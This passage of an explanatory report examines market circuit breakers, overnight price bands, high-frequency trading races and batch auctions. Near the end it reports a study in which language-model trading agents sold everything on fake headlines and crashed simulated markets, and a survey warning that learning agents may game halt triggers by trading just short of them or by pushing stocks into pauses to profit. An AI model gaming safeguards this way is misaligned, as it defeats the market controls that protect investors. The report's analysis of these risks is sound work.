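1. While the market is open, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more stock. This is safe because they can sell a little whenever the price drops.
2. Once the market closes, they can't sell. A borrower could lose everything before the dividend arrives, and the investors in the model never accept that risk. Optimists therefore have to repay all their loans by the moment of closure.
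3. Without loans, they can't afford all the stock. The price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold the rest.
4. Everyone sees this coming, so optimists start selling before the price reaches the trigger.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the prices that optimists and pessimists would each set if they were alone in the market, and w₁ and w₂ their shares of total wealth. The two prices to compare are:

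price without a circuit breaker = 1 / (w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂)

price at closure = the lower of P₁ and P₂

Suppose optimists value the stock at $100 and pessimists at $98, and optimists own 90% of the wealth. The price is about $99.80 without a circuit breaker and $98 at closure, a difference of about $1.80. If each group owned half the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker would be about $99, so closure would lower it by only about $1. The distortion is larger when pessimists own less of the wealth, which Chen and his co-authors found surprising.

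In their main example, the expected dividend has a volatility of 3% a day, the trigger is a 5% fall, and pessimists own 10% of the wealth. They calculated how the market behaves when the price is at the trigger:

| Time of day | Daily volatility without a circuit breaker | Daily volatility with one | Largest effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | About 3% | 6% | 1.2% lower |
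| Three quarters of the way through | 3% | 4.5% | 0.3% lower |

Chen and colleagues measured the magnet effect as the increase in the chance that the price reaches the trigger within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes. The effect is stronger early in the day because investors face a longer closure. Far from the trigger, the circuit breaker makes almost no difference. The difference grows as the price falls, then shrinks very close to the trigger because the price would almost certainly reach it even without a circuit breaker. Regulators who choose a trigger using data from years without a circuit breaker will therefore underestimate how often it halts trading.

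In the model, the circuit breaker makes gaps of more than 6.5% between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer, but gaps of 4.5% to 6.5% more common. A trigger for rising prices instead reduces volatility as the price approaches it.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the price can move any distance in any period, however short, which makes every borrower fear total ruin once the market closes. Chen and colleagues tried another version in which the dividend moves in 500 limited steps a day, so borrowers know the most they can lose and can keep some of their loans. In this version, the magnet effect still appeared when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they owned 90%, as in the main example, the circuit breaker raised the price and reduced volatility.

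For the same reason, the model fits a closure for the rest of the day better than a 15-minute halt, during which few borrowers would fear losing everything. It describes China's second trigger, or the US trigger at 20%, better than the halts of March 2020.

In the final version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) add that sudden drops become more common than sudden rises near the trigger, and that trading volume jumps. They also find that a circuit breaker harms investors overall when they trade to share risks, but can help when they are betting on mistaken beliefs, because closing the market limits how much they can lose.

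### Four days in January 2016

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission consulted the public on a circuit breaker that September and put it into effect on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the index in either direction from the previous close would stop trading in stocks and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

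On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both triggers, and on January 7 it did so again. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times:

| Date | Fall reached 5% | End of the 15-minute halt | Fall reached 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| January 7 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

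On January 7 investors could trade for only about 13 minutes, and the commission announced that day that it was suspending the rule. Chinese shares had lost more than 10% in four trading days.

Investors had reasons to sell in those four days with or without a circuit breaker. A survey published on January 4 pointed to shrinking output at Chinese factories, and on January 7 the central bank set a lower value for the yuan. Both events cast doubt on the statement by Jian and colleagues that no major economic news came out in that period, which would make the rule the most likely cause of the selling. News does not as easily explain why the last two percentage points of the fall took six minutes on one day and about one minute on the other.

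### Two triggers two points apart

China's rule had a lower first trigger than the American one, and its second trigger was only two percentage points further down, compared with six in the United States. The second trigger closed the market for the day, which in the United States happens only after a 20% fall.

The narrow gap alone made an early close likely. Before the first trigger on each day, futures on the CSI 300 typically moved by about 0.18% a minute, which corresponds to roughly 2.8% over a full Chinese trading day. Suppose the index reopened exactly 5% down and then moved at random at that rate, with no magnet effect at all. The chance of reaching each possible second trigger before the end of the day would have been about:

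| Date | Second trigger two points lower | Second trigger six points lower |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 25% | Less than 1% |
| January 7 | 45% | 2% |

So a market as volatile as China's would often have closed early under these rules even if nobody had hurried to sell. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model, made a similar point about the first trigger in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. He told Vereckey that the limits should have been wider in China than in the United States because Chinese share prices ordinarily move more.

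Random movement does not explain the speed, however. A two-point fall is more than four times the typical move over six minutes and about eleven times the typical move over one minute. Sell orders that had piled up during the halt could have caused this, as could a rush to sell before the market closed, which traders had 15 minutes to plan. Anyone still holding shares at 9:57 on January 7 risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day.

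The incentive to sell early was thus much stronger after the first halt than before it. Before the halt, a trader who waited risked a 15-minute delay, but afterward a fall of only two more percentage points would prevent trading until the next morning. The MWCB Working Group reports a common view that the closely spaced triggers of October 1997 had added to the selling in the same way.

The Chinese case is therefore strong evidence against setting the second trigger, which closes the market, just below the first, but much weaker evidence against halts in general. With a second trigger at 11% or 12%, the market would probably have stayed open on both days unless the news had got much worse.

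### Tests of trading before a halt

The best place to look for a magnet effect from the halt alone is the trading before China's first trigger. Jian and colleagues studied index futures minute by minute over the four days and left out everything after the index first fell 5%. They asked whether three things became more common as the index approached the trigger:

| Possible sign of a magnet effect | Finding for CSI 300 futures |
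|---|---|
| The price falls in the next minute | No clear change: about 50% even within one point of the trigger |
| Ordinary price movements get larger | No clear change |
| The price jumps suddenly | More likely: each point closer to the trigger added about 1.2 percentage points to an average chance of 1.6% a minute |

The finding on jumps is consistent with the circuit breaker making a sudden plunge more likely without steadily speeding up the fall. Trading volume also rose as a halt approached, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. This suggests that more people wanted to trade at once, as in Subrahmanyam's model, rather than that market makers had left.

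But four days in one market cannot establish much. The CSI 300 result rests on ten jumps in 624 minutes, and the statistical model used 15 variables to explain them, so one or two unusual minutes can change the answer. The link also appeared in futures on an index of smaller companies, but in futures on the 50 largest Shanghai companies it was too weak to distinguish from chance. In support of their conclusion, Jian and colleagues found no such link in an earlier period when the CSI 300 had a similarly large move but there was no circuit breaker.

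Earlier tests of halts and price limits gave mixed results. Subrahmanyam reports that Ackert, Church and Jayaraman set up an experimental market in 2001 and found that people traded faster as the price approached a trigger. This supports the first half of the argument, that traders hurry, but prices need not fall if buyers hurry too. McMillan studied limits on American stock index futures in October 1989 and found some sign of a magnet effect before the limit took hold on October 13, but the reverse before the limit on October 26.

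Prices can also speed up near a limit for a reason unrelated to fear. China limits how far each stock may move in a day, and Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors as a group pushed stocks up to the limit and sold them at a profit the next day. These investors' buying accelerated the rise. Researchers who measure only acceleration could mistake this strategy for a rush to avoid being locked in.

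### Korea's ten halts

The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index stays more than 8% below the previous close for a full minute. It applies the rule to the KOSPI and, separately, to Kosdaq, its market for smaller companies. Press reports count halts across the whole exchange, so some of the ten in 2026 may have been on Kosdaq.

On June 23 the KOSPI fell nearly 10% at its worst after a sell-off in technology shares spread worldwide from Wall Street. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reported two halts that day, one of which may have been on Kosdaq.

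On July 29, the exchange halted KOSPI trading at 12:31 p.m. after investors sold semiconductor shares over doubts about how much technology companies were spending on artificial intelligence. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted this as the eighth halt of the year. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted the tenth on November 6, when the index dropped below 5,000 points and the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix were down about 10% at one point.

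The magnet effect played little part in the halt of November 6. US stocks had fallen overnight, so Korean investors already had reason to sell when their own market opened, and the fall was over within minutes. The July halt is a better case for studying the effect because it came in the middle of the trading day, when traders could watch the index approach the trigger. In this it resembles the US halt of March 18, 2020.

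Ten halts in about ten months may mean that an 8% trigger is low for a market as volatile as Korea's was in 2026. But in Chen's model, a circuit breaker can itself increase the number of days on which prices reach the trigger. Researchers can't separate these explanations by counting halts. They would have to compare how fast the market went from, say, 6% down to 8% down with the speed of equally large falls that had no halt ahead of them.

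Korea's rule makes one such comparison easier because, unlike China's, it includes a waiting period before a halt. Once the index is down more than 8%, traders know that trading will halt in a minute unless prices recover. Selling should surge during that minute if they fear being locked in, but not if they welcome a pause or don't care about it.

The Korean record shows that a regulator can keep its rule despite frequent halts, although China's gave its rule up. Korean investors know the rule much better than Chinese investors knew theirs in its first week. Firms that have been through several halts can plan for them, which may weaken any magnet effect. American trading firms similarly reported less uncertainty after the first halt of March 2020.

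### The argument from March 2020

In 2016 a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee recommended raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%, citing evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market neared its 7% trigger. But the Chinese trigger closed the market for the day, so its American counterpart is the trigger at 20%.

The MWCB Working Group rejected the recommendation in 2021 because the S&P 500 had fallen further after each of the four halts in March 2020. The group took this as a sign that prices had reached a level largely unrelated to the triggers, and concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The one member who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger because it had no data.

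This argument does not test the claim, because a magnet effect concerns how prices move before a halt and the group looked at how far they fell afterward. Suppose that without any rule the index would have fallen 9.5% in a day. A magnet effect could make the decline reach 7% at 10:00 instead of 10:40, but after the halt it would still continue to 9.5%, just as it would without the effect.

The observation would be more useful if the index had been about to stop falling at 6.5%. A rush to sell before the halt might then have pulled it down to 7%, and prices should have recovered afterward. A further fall makes this explanation less likely, but only if no new bad news arrived in the meantime, and in March 2020 bad news arrived all day. On March 9 the index recovered to 5.5% below the previous close soon after trading resumed, and reached its low later. A magnet effect would produce such a rebound,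 but so would an ordinary recovery from a steep fall.

The near misses the group cited are better evidence. The index turned back within one percentage point of the 7% trigger on March 11 and of the 13% trigger on March 16. A very strong magnet effect would have pushed it to the trigger both times. In Chen's model, however, a magnet effect only raises the chance of a halt, so some near misses would still happen. Between 2013 and the group's report, the index fell at least 6% on five days, four of which had a halt. Five days are too few to show whether that proportion is unusually high, and on one of them, March 16, the index had already passed the 7% trigger one second after the opening.

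#### A test on futures prices

Chen and colleagues tested their model on a much larger dataset, every E-Mini trade from 2013 to 2020. They could include days without halts because they measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market approached the trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large drops became more common than large rises, and trading volume increased. These results match the model. The World Federation of Exchanges, by contrast, had found no magnet effect before the March 2020 halts.

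The E-Mini results are more relevant than the Working Group's argument because they directly concern the period before a halt. But a market close to its trigger has also just fallen a long way, and prices usually become more volatile after a large fall even without a circuit breaker, so part of the pattern would appear anyway. The acceleration close to the trigger is harder to explain this way. However, few days since 2013 have come near a 7% fall, and most of those were in March 2020, when the news alone could have made volatility jump.

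The US rule allows a natural test of whether an approaching halt speeds up selling, because a 7% fall no longer halts trading after 3:25 p.m. If it does, a market that is 6% down at 3:15 should be more volatile than one that is 6% down at 3:35, after allowing for the usual increase in trading before the close. If the fall itself causes the volatility, the cutoff should make no difference. Falls that large in the last hour have been so rare that an answer may take many years.

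Chen did not think the magnet effect had badly damaged the market in March 2020. He told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction as the S&P 500 approached the trigger, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He would prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone. That would make halts harder to predict, which should weaken the incentive to sell ahead of them. But traders would lose the advance knowledge that the Brady report considered the main advantage of planned halts.

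## Extending price limits to overnight trading

Until December 2026, the limit up-limit down plan and the market-wide circuit breaker applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., although investors could trade US shares at almost any hour of the working week. On December 6, 2026, several exchanges began trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. as well. All the exchanges had agreed on common price bands for those hours, but these are much wider than the daytime bands and do not trigger automatic pauses.

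### Private venues and their own limits

Overnight trading began on alternative trading systems, which are private venues run by brokers. Randall (2026) reported in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* that one of them, Blue Ocean, handled roughly 85% of overnight volume. Most of Blue Ocean's volume came from foreign investors, who can trade during their own working day while it is night in New York, and from firms trading with their own money.

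Overnight trading made up 0.8% of all US trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026). Griffiths (2025), in *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading*, a paper for the exchange MEMX, found that about 1,280 stocks and funds traded on an average night in April and May 2025. Investors traded only 288 shares of the typical one per night, worth about $8,500, but ten securities, including SPY, Tesla and Nvidia, accounted for almost half the value traded.

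No common price limit covered these hours, so Blue Ocean set its own. It rejected any order priced more than 20% away from the last exchange price at 7:30 p.m. Other private venues generally adopted a 20% limit too. The exchanges later described this as a market-driven response to the risks of trading at night.

The overnight venues' shared 20% limit is weak evidence that rivals will restrain themselves. A 20% limit turns away very few orders, so a venue loses almost no business by adopting it. Stopping trading when a price reached the limit would have lost them business, and none of them did it. One venue handled most of the volume, so the others had little reason to choose a different number.

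### The exchanges enter the night

In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours a day. NYSE Arca won approval for 22 hours the following February and later extended its plan to 23. Nasdaq and Cboe's EDGX exchange followed in the spring of 2026. TechSpot's *Wall Street goes (almost) always-on* (2026) counts five exchanges at the launch, including MEMX. An exchange that stayed closed overnight would have left those orders to its rivals and to Blue Ocean.

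The exchanges' rules barred them from opening overnight until the consolidated data feed could carry overnight quotes and trades. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Fifty-Fifth Amendment* (2026) lists what the feed's managers wanted in place first, which included overnight clearing and the publication of off-exchange trades but not price bands. In a letter that the LULD Plan published, the exchanges also wrote that the amendment creating the bands was "not a prerequisite" for overnight trading.

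So the exchanges could have opened overnight with no common price limit, each relying on its own safeguards. Nasdaq, for example, planned to check the prices of incoming orders and cancel clearly erroneous trades, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*. If one exchange rejected an order, the broker could have sent it to another, as happened with the NYSE's slow mode in 2010.

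### Bands that do not move

The exchanges filed Amendment 27 to the limit up-limit down plan on May 27, 2026, and the SEC approved it on August 5. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out how the bands work:

1. The primary listing exchange takes two reference prices for each stock. One is the day's official closing price, and the other is the price of the last full-sized trade on any venue before 7:45 p.m.
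2. It sets the lower band 20% below the lower of the two prices and the upper band 20% above the higher.
3. It sends the bands to the consolidated data feed by 8:55 p.m., and the feed distributes them before trading starts at 9:00.

Suppose a stock closes at $100 and then falls to $88 by 7:45 p.m. after the company reports poor earnings. The overnight bands are $70.40 and $120. A private venue that used only the $88 price would have set them at $70.40 and $105.60. Using the $100 close as a second reference price leaves room for the stock to recover if investors decide they overreacted.

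For cheaper stocks, a minimum width often replaces the 20%. The band must be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. For leveraged funds, the exchanges multiply both the percentage and the minimum by the leverage ratio. If the price does not change after the close, the rule gives these bands:

| Closing price | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $120 |
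| $100, fund with three times leverage | $40 | $160 |
| $10 | $7 | $13 |
| $2 | None | $5 |
| $0.50 | None | $1.50 |

A stock that closes at $3 or less can therefore fall to almost nothing overnight without reaching a band. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but the plan gives the least overnight protection to holders of the lowest-priced stocks, which are also the most likely to pause during the day.

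The overnight bands limit how far a stock can fall but not how fast, because their reference price is fixed. The daytime bands do the reverse. A large stock at $100 can drop to $80 in a second at 2 a.m., but in the middle of the day it would enter a limit state at $95. If news then justifies a price of $70, the stock cannot trade that low until the overnight bands lapse at 4 a.m.

#### What happens at the band

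Trading does not stop automatically when a price reaches an overnight band, but venues must not execute trades or display prices outside it. A stock with a lower band of $80 therefore stays at $80 if it has many sellers and no buyers. The listing exchange may, but need not, halt the stock if orders keep arriving outside the bands or the bands are preventing a realistic price. A stock halted this way cannot reopen before 4 a.m.

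In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges explained that a daytime pause ends in an auction, and that they expected too few overnight orders for an auction to work well. Their argument is sound. The auctions of August 24, 2015 showed that reopening with too few buyers can do serious damage, and far fewer buyers are present at midnight than were present that morning.

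Under this choice, however, a halt at 10 p.m. locks investors in for six hours instead of five minutes. The longer halt could strengthen any magnet effect, although sellers can't know exactly when a halt will come, because the exchange decides case by case.

#### Who must obey, and for how long

The amendment's main achievement is applying the bands to every venue that trades US-listed stocks between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., including private ones such as Blue Ocean. A broker can no longer avoid one venue's limit by trading on another, although the width of that limit came from the private venues.

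The exchanges call the present bands a first phase. They had the listing exchanges calculate the bands because the feed's operators were busy with other changes, and they chose one percentage for all ordinary stocks because it was easy to understand. In the second phase, they expect the feed's operators to calculate the bands, as they do in the daytime. They also expect the bands to move with the market and perhaps to be narrower for large stocks. They hope to introduce these changes by the fourth quarter of 2027. The first phase stays in force until a replacement takes effect.

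### The first night

Overnight trading on the exchanges began as planned at 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, Associated Press reported the next morning. The price bands very probably took effect at the same time. The SEC had approved them for that date, and EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reported that Kevin Tyrrell, the NYSE's chief product officer, had said two days before the launch that the session would have 20% limits. But neither Associated Press nor Randall mentioned the bands in their launch reports, so the evidence that they took effect comes from earlier plans and announcements.

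Investors were also protected that night because the exchanges accept only orders with a price limit in the overnight session. This rules out the market orders that did so much harm in August 2015. Investors may need this protection because overnight spreads on S&P 500 stocks are about three times as wide as daytime ones, according to Citadel Securities figures that Randall cites.

### Whether 20% is the right width

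To estimate how often the bands would affect trading, the exchanges studied trades on Blue Ocean. Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% from its reference price, so its data contained no trades beyond that limit. The exchanges therefore counted trades more than 18% from the reference price, assuming that if many orders crossed the limit, many others would come close to it. On an average night, they found no S&P 500 stocks in that range and about one other stock or fund. These made up less than 0.1% of volume.

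The finding supports the claim that the bands will rarely interfere with trading, but it also suggests that they will rarely protect anyone, at least on ordinary nights. The exchanges argue that the bands are valuable on unusual nights.

Griffiths tested a narrower band of 10% around the 7:30 p.m. price. Prices of large stocks and funds in Tier 1 moved outside it in only about 0.5% of cases, compared with 5% in Tier 2. He suggested a 10% band for Tier 1 and a 20% band for Tier 2. Nearly all of the Tier 1 trading that a 10% band would have blocked took place in one week of April 2025, when fears about tariffs drove prices down. In the session that ended on April 7, the band would have blocked 7.2% of the dollar value traded.

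Tesla's trading that night shows a drawback of a fixed reference price. The stock traded between $208.56 and $218.24, a range of less than 5%, but those prices were 7.4% to 11.5% below the reference price. A fixed 10% band would have blocked every trade below about $212, although the market was fairly steady around a new price. A moving band of the same width would have followed the price down. Griffiths proposed moving bands only for the most active securities, because a moving average makes sense for a stock that trades as often at night as Tesla, but not for one with 288 shares traded.

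### What traders told MEMX

The paper also reports a poll that MEMX ran in May and June 2025, before the exchanges had proposed any overnight bands. Employees of more than 20 firms took part, including market makers, large investors and brokers for small investors. They answered as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Extend limit up-limit down to all hours when exchanges are open? | 74% yes |
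| Change the plan to make this possible? | 93% wanted wider bands, a new reference price or both |
| Allow market-wide halts outside regular hours? | 65% yes |
| Change the rules on clearly erroneous trades for overnight trading? | 77% yes |

The poll suggests that many firms want a limit on their own trading, as long as it also binds their competitors. But it covers few firms, and those that cared most about overnight trading were probably the most likely to answer. MEMX also has a commercial interest in overnight trading, because an affiliate supplies the technology for Blue Ocean and 24X.

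Only the first two answers correspond to anything in Amendment 27. The respondents favoured limits whenever the market is open, but the amendment's new bands end at 4 a.m.

### The hours and rules still missing

Exchanges now trade for 23 hours on most working days, and a common price limit for single stocks covers 13 and a half of them:

| New York time | Common limit on single stocks | Market-wide circuit breaker |
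|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | Fixed bands, no automatic pause | No |
| 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. | None | No |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | Moving bands and trading pauses | Yes |
| 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. | None | No |

The exchanges deliberately set no price limits in the early morning. Many companies publish earnings and other news before the market opens, and the exchanges did not want bands based on the previous day's prices to keep stocks from responding. Prices do need to move then, but the daytime plan handles news with a pause and an auction, so the exchanges had options other than no limits at all.

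The lack of a market-wide halt overnight is a larger gap. If share prices fell 8% at 1 a.m., trading would continue all night. Unless prices recovered, the first halt would come at about 9:30 a.m., when most investors had just arrived. The halt on March 16, 2020, was similar, coming one second into the trading day. Extending the rule is not simple, because nobody publishes the S&P 500 overnight. Griffiths suggested that SPY's price might replace it, but was unsure whether enough investors trade SPY at night.

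The price limits on futures make the mismatch worse. CME stops S&P 500 futures from falling more than 7% overnight, while SPY can now fall as much as 20% on the exchanges. In a severe sell-off, traders who could no longer sell futures would sell SPY instead, as they did in March 2020.

Longer trading hours could shorten the market-wide halt that follows a 20% fall. The halt lasts for the rest of the trading day, which used to mean until 4 a.m., but the data feed now starts a new trading day at 8 p.m. Griffiths warned that, unless the exchanges amended their rules, trading could resume at around 9 p.m. on the evening of the crash. Of those polled, 21% wanted that, and 54% preferred to wait for the next morning's opening auction.

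### The proposal that failed

Amendment 27 took ten weeks and drew no public comments. Amendment 23, which the exchanges proposed at the request of fund companies, would have halved the daytime bands of about 2,000 ETPs. After almost 11 months, the SEC rejected it in September 2024 because it found the evidence too weak.

After the SEC questioned their first study, the exchanges submitted a second in June 2024 to support their proposal, according to the SEC's order in the Federal Register. The new study used better methods and added a separate analysis of commodity funds, but that analysis still covered only 65 of the 2,000 funds. Average volatility in the new data was several times the median, a sign that some funds were far more volatile than most and might need wide bands.

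The exchanges also pointed out that funds paused less often after moving into Tier 1. They acknowledged that heavier trading by itself could have reduced the pauses, since a fund moves into Tier 1 when investors trade it more.

The SEC was arguably too harsh in stressing that prices had come back after only 52% of the blocked trades. That figure was one of the lower results in the second study and was apparently weighted by the number of shares. When the exchanges counted by trades, they found that prices came back more than 60% of the time. The SEC replied, fairly, that small trades drove the difference, but that still leaves some evidence that narrower bands would have protected small investors.

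The case supports having an outside body approve price limits that competing exchanges write. The exchanges first used a method that overstated the benefits of their proposal, and they corrected it only after the SEC objected. SEC rules put the burden of proof on the exchanges, so doubts about the data counted against the change.

That burden also favours the status quo, which overnight meant no common price limit. For Amendment 27, the SEC accepted a simple count from one private venue, with stocks sorted into three broad groups. It had good reason to be less demanding, since a 20% band blocks few trades and the alternative was no common limit. If the review had taken as long as the one for Amendment 23, the decision would have come in April 2027, more than four months after the exchanges began overnight trading.

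The second phase may face the stricter test. The exchanges will then ask to replace an existing rule, possibly with narrower bands, and will need evidence on thousands of securities that hardly trade at night. If they cannot produce that evidence by late 2027, the temporary bands could last for years.

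## Trading pauses as a model for military rivals and AI agents

The overnight price bands, like the daytime pauses and the market-wide circuit breaker, affect trading only after a large price move. On an ordinary day, trading firms are still free to compete to be faster by millionths of a second. These rules are emergency stops, whereas a speed limit slows everyone all the time. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the rules elsewhere, because an army or a software company that fears being slower than its rivals has that fear even when there is no emergency.

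### Slowing the race between emergencies

Exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this practice creates the race for speed. Suppose a market maker offers shares of the S&P 500 fund SPY at $500.00, and the E-Mini in Chicago jumps, so SPY is worth $500.05. The market maker and nine other firms see the jump at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, and the others try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The rest of the time the market maker loses five cents a share, although it had the same information as the others and reacted as quickly. It covers these losses by charging all investors a wider spread.

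Each firm gains by being slightly faster than the others, so they all pay for faster cables and computers and end up level again. Budish and colleagues found that a typical gap between the prices of the E-Mini and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 before traders closed it, and only 7 in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes these profits as apparently constant despite the race for speed.

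Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a tenth of a second (in 2013, they gave one second as an example) and then match them all at a single price, much like a very short reopening auction. The market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. If it missed that deadline, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price to about $500.05.

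Speed would still help when news arrives just before an auction. If one firm is faster than another by a time δ, and each interval has length τ, the faster firm has an advantage only when the news falls in the last δ of the interval:

share of news that rewards speed = δ / τ

With intervals of a tenth of a second, a lead of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) would then matter for 0.1% of news, rather than every time, as it does under continuous trading.

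#### Counting the races

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, which makes races hard to count. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted them using the messages that trading firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the fall of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

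| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Frequency | About one race a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, an index of large London-listed companies |
| Most common length | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | About 20% |
| Concentration | Six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses |
| Value of an average race | About half of the smallest price step |
| Total at stake in the world's stock markets | About $5 billion a year |

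These races cost an investor only about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. But Aquilina and colleagues attributed roughly a third of the effective spread to them, and estimated that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They extrapolated the worldwide total from one exchange's 2015 data, and Budish co-wrote both the proposal and the study that supports it. The count of races is harder to dispute because it comes from the exchange's records.

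#### A delay of 350 microseconds

The exchange IEX slows trading in a simpler way. Incoming orders pass through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds, while IEX's own computers receive other exchanges' prices without that delay. Some investors ask IEX to keep their orders in line with the market price. When the market rises, IEX can raise the price of their sell orders before a faster trader buys at the old price.

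Orders with a fixed price gain much less from the delay. The market maker's cancellation goes through the same coil as the rival's buy order, so whichever enters first also leaves first. The delay therefore protects some investors from the race but doesn't end it.

#### Objections to batches

Batch auctions would face the problem that weakened the NYSE's slow mode. If one exchange adopted them alone, traders who wanted an immediate price would go to another. Exchanges also earn money from the speed race that batch auctions would end, partly by selling fast data. The SEC would probably have to require batches on every venue at the same instants, and it has no authority over the futures markets, where many of the races start.

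A market maker that buys a stock in one auction also can't be sure of selling the futures contract in the next, so it takes some extra risk. Linked prices could drift apart for up to a tenth of a second, because arbitrageurs could not trade between auctions. That hardly matters to a person saving for retirement, but it would matter more if regulators chose much longer intervals.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would put more orders in the book, which should make small flash crashes less likely. Batch auctions would probably not have prevented the crash of May 6, 2010, because with one every tenth of a second, there would have been 12,000 in twenty minutes, and the fund manager's program could have sold in one after another. They might have reduced the "hot potato" trading among high-frequency firms and so slowed the program, but only a pause could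 have given stock traders the minutes they needed to check their data.

### AI traders under the existing rules

Pauses in US stocks depend on five features that other rivals may lack:

- The SEC has authority over every stock exchange.
- Trading venues enforce the limit themselves by refusing trades.
- The trigger is public, so everyone can see a stop coming.
- Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades.
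- Trading resumes through an auction, and firms rehearse the restart.

These rules all apply to software that trades US stocks, whether or not it uses AI. The newest kind is the AI agent, a program in which a large language model plans a step, takes it and reacts to the result. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by such agents by September 2026, and that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund had advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether they needed new or revised halts for crashes that begin with AI trading.

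The main worry is that many agents will react in the same way. Wang and Saxena tested how three language models traded a position in one stock. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents decided as these models had:

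| Simulated test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fake headline, 400 agents | The market crashed in every run |
| Fake headline, 300 runs | The limit up-limit down pause never started |
| A fall like that of 2010, plus 400 agents that sell when prices drop | The fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% |
| Automatic order freeze and fixed loss limits outside the model | Both effects disappeared |

Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived together. The price may therefore have stopped falling before it had stayed at a band for the 15 seconds required to trigger a pause. This is a gap in the pause, but the plan as a whole might still work. On a real exchange, the price bands would still block the most extreme sales. Real investors also give their agents different instructions, so 400 agents would probably act less alike than they did in the simulation.

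The two remedies that worked in the simulation are controls at the trading firm. One freezes orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other caps losses regardless of the model's output. Wang and Saxena found neither in the published code of seven academic trading systems. The SEC's market access rule already requires brokers to screen orders, but a firm can do this badly, as Knight Capital did. Freezing agents helps only while they are selling. On May 6, many firms' own limits switched off programs that were buying, and prices fell further. If AI agents came to do much of the market making, freezing all of them could empty the order book.

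A five-minute pause could be more useful to a language-model agent than it was to the trading programs of 2010, which stopped until a person restarted them. The agent could use the time to check whether a headline is true. But Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs, and none of them both traces where a report came from and compares it with other sources before trading. Agents built that way would still sell on a false headline after the pause.

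*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that agents that learn may also adapt to the rules, by trading just short of a trigger or exploiting predictable price moves after a halt. Exploiting those moves might do some good. Prices often bounced back after the pauses of early 2020, and a program that had learned this would buy at the reopening, when buyers are scarce. But a program that pushed a stock into a pause to profit from the rebound would be a problem. The survey suggests triggers that also take account of order flow and signs of coordination between agents. These would be harder to exploit, but also harder for honest traders to foresee.

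### AI agents outside the stock market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to buy, sell and bargain on behalf of people and companies. In one of their examples, two assistants try to book the same accommodation. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, and the assistant that gives way is compensated in a currency made for agents. Tomašev and colleagues think users will want their assistants to bargain faster and faster to get better deals, which they call high-frequency negotiation.

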